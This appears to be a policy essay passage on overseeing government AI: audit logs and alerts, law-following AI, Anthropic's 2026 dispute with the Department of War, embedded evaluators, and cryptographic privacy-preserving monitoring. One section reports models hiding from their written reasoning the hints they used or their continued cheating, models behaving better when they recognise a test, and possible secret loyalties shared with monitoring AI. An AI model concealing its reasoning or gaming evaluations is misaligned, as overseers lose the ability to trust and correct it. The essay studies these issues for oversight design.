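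Nobody could read all these logs, so software would flag suspicious behaviour and alert an outside body, ideally something like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court or a committee of Congress. If a department's AI systems took ten million actions a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, the committee would get 100 false alerts a day. Spending half an hour on each would take six or seven full-time staff with security clearances, which Congress could easily afford.

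The department shouldn't decide what the software looks for, because the department's head could then exempt his own orders. The committee could also test the software, much as investigators test police officers with planted wallets. Someone would give an AI system a staged unlawful instruction, and the committee would check whether the alert arrived.

Someone could hide an AI system by leaving it out of the logs, so Forethought also wants to let whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress, and to strengthen the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Auditors might find a hidden system by comparing an agency's computing bills with its logs.

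Congress also needs answers from the companies that supply the AI. In November 2026, Defense Daily reported that President Trump had directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to coordinate their replies with it. The directive alerts the president's staff to what Congress is investigating, and it may make contractors less willing to help Congress.

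An agency could also use the logs to monitor its staff for loyalty. An employee who asks a chatbot whether her boss's order is legal leaves a record of her doubts, and her boss could search for it. Agency heads therefore shouldn't be able to search the logs freely, and someone outside the agency should review any searches they make.

### Reading an AI's reasoning

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people because they show their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can check. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, whereas a bribed officer doesn't write down why she let a container through. If a model writes that it will delete a file to hide it from auditors, a second program can raise the alarm immediately.

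But the written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the model. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that a model penalised for writing about its plans to cheat could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, also suggests that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable.

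Records of an AI system's actions are more reliable than its own account of them. If separate software logs the files the system opened and the messages it sent, the log doesn't depend on the system's honesty. Testing the system with simulated orders can also help, though a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

So Forethought's claim seems right about what an AI system did but doubtful about why the system did it. In the customs officer's case, knowing what she did is nearly enough, and the log shows that she released the container. Knowing the action is less helpful when an AI system moves an army unit's fuel to the capital, because the move could be preparation for a parade or for a coup. Using a second AI to judge the purpose is risky if both systems come from the same developer, since they might share a flaw or a secret loyalty.

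### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An alert about an unlawful order may arrive after an AI system has carried it out, whereas a law-following AI would refuse the order. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to their users only within the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government.

O'Keefe and colleagues would have AI agents obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They point out that current models can read ordinary legal texts and reason about them, whereas earlier scholars had mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. They would also impose legal duties directly on AI agents, somewhat as the law already does with companies.

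Mistakes could still make such a system hard to accept. Suppose an army gives its AI 10,000 orders a year, ten of them unlawful, and the AI refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would block nine unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones. An hour's delay may not matter for a supply order, but it could kill soldiers under fire.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law the AI should follow. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that waterboarding prisoners was legal, and the department later withdrew the advice. An AI that deferred to the government's lawyers would have accepted that advice. If it followed only court rulings, it would often have none to apply, because many secret programmes never reach a court. Forethought treats this as an open question, along with which laws the AI should follow and where the duty should apply. It also suggests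 a narrower rule that government AI must not help to undermine the constitutional order, but accepts that this would be hard to assess.

Designers also have to decide what the AI does after it refuses an order. If it just refuses a general's order to cut off parliament's electricity, he can try another system. If it also reports him to a court, the court may have time to act. But officials will stop asking an AI for legal advice if it reports every doubtful question. A reasonable compromise might be to log every refused order in a record the official can't delete, and to send an immediate alert only for the most serious crimes.

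### Would AI-assisted police be enough?

Some critics think law-following AI would add little if developers can already make AI do what its users want. They argue that police could use obedient AI to find evidence and infer motives far better than detectives can now, and that AI systems could have fewer rights than people and be easier to inspect. Someone willing to use AI to commit a crime would therefore expect to be caught, which would usually deter them.

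Other people reply that police mostly act after a crime, which is too late if the crime threatens humanity's survival. To prevent such crimes, the police might have to monitor AI systems continuously. People couldn't keep up with such fast systems, so the police would need trustworthy AI to monitor them. Criminals' AI might find new ways to hide, though the critics answer that police AI would improve too.

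The critics are fairly convincing about fraud and bribery, where the threat of a later conviction still deters people, but much less so about coups, which nobody can punish once they succeed. They also accept a lot of surveillance. Police who can infer anybody's motives would have much of the power that makes near-total monitoring dangerous, whereas an AI can refuse to forge a document without knowing anything about the rest of the population. Building AI to refuse such requests should reduce the need for surveillance, though police would still have to deal with people who use AI that doesn't refuse.

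### Anthropic and the Department of War

Law-following AI would not prevent harmful uses of AI that the law allows. In 2026, Anthropic had a dispute over this issue with the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The department had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the contract terms. Anthropic's usage policy let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't read the department's prompts or alter a model once the department was running it. The government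 version of Claude did record a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic couldn't see these scores, but they could be useful to an outside monitor.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He pointed out that the government can buy information about ordinary Americans (Tom's Hardware, *US judge sides with Anthropic*). An official could use AI to combine those purchases into a detailed record of someone's life, possibly without breaking any law.

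The department held that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to use lawful force, so no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions only if the department called the company in real time to request them. Having to make that call during a battle would be a serious problem. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

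On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) also stressed his support for using AI to defend democracies, so he was not objecting to military work in general.

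More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. That same morning, Michael had emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

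Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how the difference between the laws let the courts reach opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
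| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did Hegseth act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Final ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier but had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

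The majority in Washington thought this concession didn't matter much, because Anthropic's training could still limit what Claude would do during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists evidence that persuaded the court. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had reportedly objected to a possible military operation. Both examples look weaker in the California record. The only agency refusals described there involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

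On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, before the court had decided, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, noting that it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

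For now, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding. The department can order them to stop using Claude on its contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the wider ban. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post relaying a CNBC interview, quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms barred weapons development and battlefield management. His description goes well beyond the two restrictions in the court record.

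### A check on power, or another power?

Anthropic's refusal worked somewhat like a general's resignation. It made public a disagreement that the two sides might otherwise have settled in private, but it didn't stop the government from finding another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A refusal this easy to get around is a fairly weak check, but it also gives the company little power over the state.

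That would change if only one company could supply what the government needed. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes how, if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a company a few months ahead could soon have systems far more powerful than anyone else's. The police and the army might then depend on that company even for protection against its own AI. Its refusal would be close to a veto over the government, and voters couldn't remove its chief executive.

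Even a company with good intentions may choose its limits badly, or drop them when a contract is large enough. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. His concern about accountability is reasonable, though refusing to sell for a particular purpose gives a company much less power than being able to switch off a weapon in battle. Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic could switch off a weapon in this way.

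Some people who sympathise with Anthropic also don't want companies to set these limits. The digital rights group EFF complains in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Congress has left Americans' privacy to the whims of private companies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise thinks surveillance and autonomous weapons are matters for Congress.

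Forethought thinks Congress could act fairly soon, because it has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and could add new rules to them. Only a Defense Department directive currently governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time. Congress could also stop agencies from buying data that they would need legal authority to collect themselves. If these limits were law, a government that wanted to remove them would have to persuade legislators instead of threatening a supplier.

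Legislation may also be necessary for law-following AI. If Claude is a supply chain risk because its training might make it refuse a task during an operation, the same could be true of an AI trained to refuse unlawful orders. Even if the department wanted only lawful uses, it would worry about the AI refusing lawful orders by mistake. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the similar question of whether a logistics company would count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. If Congress required military AI to refuse certain orders, the department would find it much harder to blacklist a supplier for training its AI to do so.

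### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies need monitoring too, and Planned Obsolescence argues that a third party has to verify that they keep their commitments. On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged the same. Later that month, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors but that no court can enforce.

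An evaluator inside a company could see far more than one who receives a finished model for a few weeks. She could examine models that staff already use but the public hasn't seen, and check who is allowed to change how they are trained. Anyone who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would have to do so during training. She could do this work without reading customers' conversations.

An evaluator's findings are less reliable if the company chooses, pays and can dismiss her. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that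 a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let an independent body assign the evaluators.

The evaluators shouldn't report only to the executive branch. Forethought notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If evaluators also gave the government private knowledge of a company's weaknesses, officials could use it to force the company to drop limits they disliked. This would be harder if the evaluators also reported to a bipartisan congressional committee.

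Even an excellent evaluator at Anthropic wouldn't know how the Department of War was using Claude, because Anthropic couldn't see the prompts. Only someone with access to the department's logs could check.

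## Monitoring designed to reveal only violations

An outside reviewer who read all of a department's AI logs would find any unlawful orders, but she would also learn its lawful secrets, which would give her a lot of power over it. Privacy-preserving monitoring is meant to avoid this by revealing only whether someone broke a specified rule. If it works, a government could check its officials thoroughly while the reviewers learned almost nothing else about them, so near-total monitoring might no longer bring near-total control.

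### The dog and the bag

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel described two ways that surveillance could fail. Too much could help a government become authoritarian, and too little could fail to stop attacks with the kind of easily made weapon that worries Bostrom. People usually assume that reducing one danger increases the other.

Garfinkel thinks better design can weaken this trade-off. Suppose a police officer wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. If she opens it, she also sees the owner's letters and medicines. A bomb-sniffing dog lets her check for a bomb without seeing anything else, and the owner can hear whether it barked, so she can't easily lie about the result. But the dog protects privacy less if it is inaccurate, because every false bark leads her to open an innocent person's bag.

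Software can do the dog's job by examining data so that no person has to see it. Like Forethought, Garfinkel thinks software is also easier to audit than people. An auditor can read a program's source code but can't read an officer's mind. If thousands of offices use the same program, she can check it once instead of checking thousands of officers. She can also measure how often the program is wrong, whereas hardly anyone knows how often a particular officer's suspicions are correct.

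This seems right for simple programs, but reading source code is less reliable than it sounds. Security products have carried hidden back doors for years despite expert review, and testers can try only a small share of the situations a program might meet. If every office uses the same program, a single secret change can also corrupt them all at once. Auditors therefore need some way to confirm what the program actually did.

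### One phone among 150,000

When the FBI was hunting a pair of bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, it obtained records of the phones that had been near three of the banks when they were robbed. The records covered about 150,000 users. Only one phone had been near all three banks, and its owner was one of the robbers. But the FBI had also collected everyone else's numbers, and the public doesn't know whether it kept them.

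Private set intersection finds the entries that several lists share without revealing the rest. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) shows how three government agencies could have used it in this case.

Their method needs encryption whose layers can be applied in any order. One version raises a number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Suppose the phone number is 5, the prime is 23, and two agencies have the secret powers 3 and 7. The first agency turns 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. The second agency then turns 10 into 14. In the opposite order, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. The same phone number therefore always ends up as the same code, and neither agency can decode it alone. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes the secret powers impractical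 to work out.

The search then goes like this:

1. A repository stores each phone number under three layers of encryption, one for each agency. This encryption includes random noise, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can spot matches.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer from every entry and adds a temporary layer of the kind described above.
3. Once all three have done this, identical phone numbers have identical codes. The agencies pick out the codes that appear on all three lists.
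4. If there are far more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can decode the results. Otherwise the agencies decode only the matches.

With 150,000 entries, the search took 10.5 minutes on test machines. The same researchers' earlier version, published in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), took nearly two hours, which would still be fast enough for most investigations.

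Segal and colleagues also describe a way to collect a suspect's contacts in encrypted form. If everyone phones 30 people, a search that goes three calls out from one suspect reaches 27,000 people, nearly all of them irrelevant. Their protocol limits how far the search can go and stops it from continuing through very busy numbers, since two people who phoned the same pizza restaurant probably don't know each other.

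An anti-corruption agency could use both methods on the customs officer who arranges her bribe by phone. It could compare a known smuggler's encrypted contacts with an encrypted list of customs officers' numbers, and decode only the numbers on both lists. Nobody would learn whom the other officers had called. A match would give investigators a reason to check the containers that officer handles, but it wouldn't prove bribery, because an officer might have a cousin who knows the smuggler.

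### Proving that an agency followed its rule

Agencies often keep their monitoring methods secret because people who know them can avoid getting caught. A smuggler who knows which kinds of containers customs officers open will use a different kind. But if the methods are secret, the public can't tell whether officers follow them.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he has good reason to believe her, but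 he still doesn't know which ball is red.

An agency can combine such proofs with a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It publishes a short code computed from a document. The code reveals nothing about the document, but the agency can't later substitute a different document without being caught. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), Joshua Kroll and colleagues use these tools to achieve "procedural regularity", meaning that an agency decides every case under a rule it fixed beforehand.

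The customs service could commit in January to a secret rule for choosing which containers to open, then publish with each decision a proof that it had followed the rule. An officer who released a container the rule had selected couldn't produce a valid proof. She could still enter a false weight or port of origin, because the proof shows only that the rule was applied correctly to the data entered. Someone would have to check some of the data against the real containers.

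*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applies the same tools to secret court orders. American judges can order technology companies to hand over a suspect's data and forbid them to tell the suspect. Judges often forget to unseal these orders when the need for secrecy ends. Officials can also abuse the system. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

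Under one proposal, a judge who signs an order would post a commitment to it on a public ledger, along with the date when the secrecy ends. The police would post a commitment to their request for data and a proof that it matched a judge's order. The company would do the same for the data it supplied. A prosecutor with a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge, so her proof would fail in public.

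Generating a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes on the researchers' test machine, and checking one took less than half a second. But Frankle and colleagues concede that technology alone can't make the ledger match what really happens. If the police and a company secretly agree to post nothing, the ledger won't show it. A judge might still notice the omission when prosecutors use the data in court, but an official who only wants to spy on someone will never take the data to court.

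### Splitting the keys

If one office can decrypt everything, its director can read whatever he likes. Secret sharing divides a key among several holders so that none of them can use it alone. Suppose the key is 42. A computer gives the first two holders random numbers below 100, say 91 and 68, and gives the third holder 83. The three numbers add up to 242, and the last two digits are the key. Anyone with only two of the numbers learns nothing about the key, because every value from 00 to 99 is still possible.

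The court-order system uses this method to count secret orders. Each judge splits her figures into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve appeals courts, which jointly calculate the national total without learning any judge's figures. The public would then know how often courts approved this kind of surveillance. The appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges.

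A key can also be designed to work with only some of its holders, such as any two out of three. This makes accidents less damaging but abuse easier. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable and a 20% chance of giving in to an improper demand. If all three are needed, the system is unavailable 14% of the time, and a ruler has a 0.8% chance of opening the data. If two are enough, the system is unavailable less than 1% of the time, but the ruler's chance rises to about 10%. These figures assume that the holders are independent. If the president can dismiss all three, the true risk may be close to the chance that one person gives in.

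### From prototypes to use

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) combines these techniques in one framework. It defines structured transparency as enforcing a rule, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. Bostrom also proposed structured transparency for his surveillance system. The table applies the framework's five components to an imaginary check for suspicious deposits in customs officers' bank accounts.

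| Component | What the bank check would need |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The agency runs the check without seeing anyone's balance |
| Output privacy | The agency can't use the result to work out anything else about an officer's finances |
| Input verification | The figures really come from the banks |
| Output verification | The agency ran the approved check correctly |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the check without the agreement of everyone entitled to a say |

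Trask and colleagues think such a system would help with the problem of who monitors the monitors, which they call the recursive oversight problem. An auditor normally has to see private data to check how someone else uses it, so she could misuse it too. If she can test encrypted data for signs of fraud, she learns only the results, which would give her little to blackmail anyone with. She could still take a bribe to ignore a result, unless someone else also received it.

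Real uses have mostly been narrower than this. Estonian researchers linked tax and education records, without seeing either set, to study whether students who worked were less likely to graduate. Employers in Boston have calculated the city's gender pay gap without showing each other their payrolls. In 2025, Google announced that its phone wallet would use zero-knowledge proofs to confirm a user's age without revealing a date of birth. Estonia's tax board evaluated a prototype for finding tax fraud by comparing companies' encrypted accounts, which Garfinkel mistakenly believed the government had put into use. There is no public sign that the FBI or the American courts have adopted the systems designed for them.

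Simple searches of encrypted data are cheap to compute. In tests by Segal and colleagues, collecting about 150,000 encrypted contacts would have used roughly two and a half hours of processor time, which costs less than a dollar at ordinary cloud prices. Without encryption, it would have taken less than ten seconds. Connecting the systems of real phone companies and government agencies would probably cost far more. Complex analysis is also much harder on encrypted data, so nobody could currently run something like Bostrom's freedom tags this way.

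### Mostly false alarms

A system that reveals only violations would have to distinguish them from lawful conduct. Databases don't record which payments are bribes, so software has to look for signs of bribery, such as an unexplained deposit, and some honest officials will show the same signs.

Suppose a government uses software to check two million officials, of whom 0.1%, or 2,000, are guilty. The software flags 99% of the guilty, or 1,980 officials, and 1% of the innocent, or 19,980. Only about 9% of the flags are correct, because there are 999 innocent officials for every guilty one. The table shows how strongly the share of correct flags depends on the error rate for innocent people.

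| Innocent officials flagged | Number of false flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19,980 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,998 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 91% |

Encryption does not reduce these errors. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the software applied the approved test to everyone, but the test would still be wrong about ten of every eleven people it flagged. The 99% figure is also too high, because an officer who takes a bribe in cash and keeps it at home leaves no deposit to find.

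Supporters can fairly reply that the software flags only about 1% of officials, and that a flag could lead to a second test instead of an accusation. That test could use different evidence, such as how often the officer released containers that later proved suspicious. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 91% of the officials who failed both would be guilty. But 19,980 innocent people would still have their work examined more closely, and both tests might wrongly flag an honest officer because their job is unusual.

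The problem is much worse for rare crimes. If only 20 of the two million officials were plotting a coup, only about one in a thousand of the original software's flags would be correct. This is another reason to monitor the few people who could lead a coup, rather than search the whole civil service for plotters.

### Who writes the rule?

The protocol that finds a phone present at three bank robberies could also find every phone present at three protests. It would protect the privacy of people who attended only one or two, and give the police a list of the most committed protesters. Cryptography can enforce a rule whether or not the rule is good. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they say that one must always ask "ideal for whom?" about an ideal flow of information.

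In 2021, Apple planned to have iPhones compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The design combined private set intersection with secret sharing so that Apple could not examine anything until an account had about 30 matches. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as political cartoons. Apple said that it would refuse, and that it would use only images listed by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. It dropped the plan in 2022, and the next year it argued that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

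The problem is worse if the rule is secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, explores whether cryptography could hold officials accountable even when the law they apply is classified. A proof that an agency had obeyed a secret law would help restrain an officer who wanted to break it. But if the law allowed the agency to track the president's opponents, the agency could do so and still produce a valid proof.

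Segal and colleagues would require public rules for any search that touches people who aren't suspects, though the details of a particular investigation could stay secret. Public rules would let voters and courts object to a search for protesters. They would also warn some criminals, since a bank robber who knows about phone searches can leave his phone at home. That drawback seems acceptable for a power that covers so many innocent people.

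A ruler could also compel the key-holders to cooperate without changing the rule. Segal and colleagues suggest dividing the keys among three agencies, one for each branch of government, which is much safer than using three agencies under the same president. They accept that the protection fails if all three collude. The ruler might not need the keys, because he could demand the original records from the phone companies, which still have them. Splitting the keys protects people best when nobody holds an unencrypted copy.

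Supporters of these systems have good replies. Segal and colleagues say that if every agency colluded, people would be no worse off than they are now, when agencies collect the data unencrypted. Many known abuses are also the work of individual officials rather than rulers. An officer who wants to track his ex-wife can't rewrite the law or compel three agencies to help him, so split keys would stop him before he found anything. An ordinary audit log would only record the search. And a ruler who has to change a public rule or threaten a judge is more likely to attract attention than one who quietly searches a database.

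Trask and colleagues add that institutions will find it harder to claim they need a copy of everyone's data once they can do the same work without one. If a police force could find the bank robber's phone through a private search and still demanded all 150,000 records, people would have good reason to suspect that it wanted the records for something else.

The claim that people would be no worse off is the least convincing, because it assumes that the government would do the same amount of monitoring either way. Garfinkel points out that objections to surveillance limit what governments can build. If the public accepted a check on every citizen's bank account because of encryption, a later ruler would inherit a system that the public might otherwise have refused. It therefore seems safer to start with searches that agencies already carry out, and to require those agencies to delete the unencrypted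 records they no longer need.
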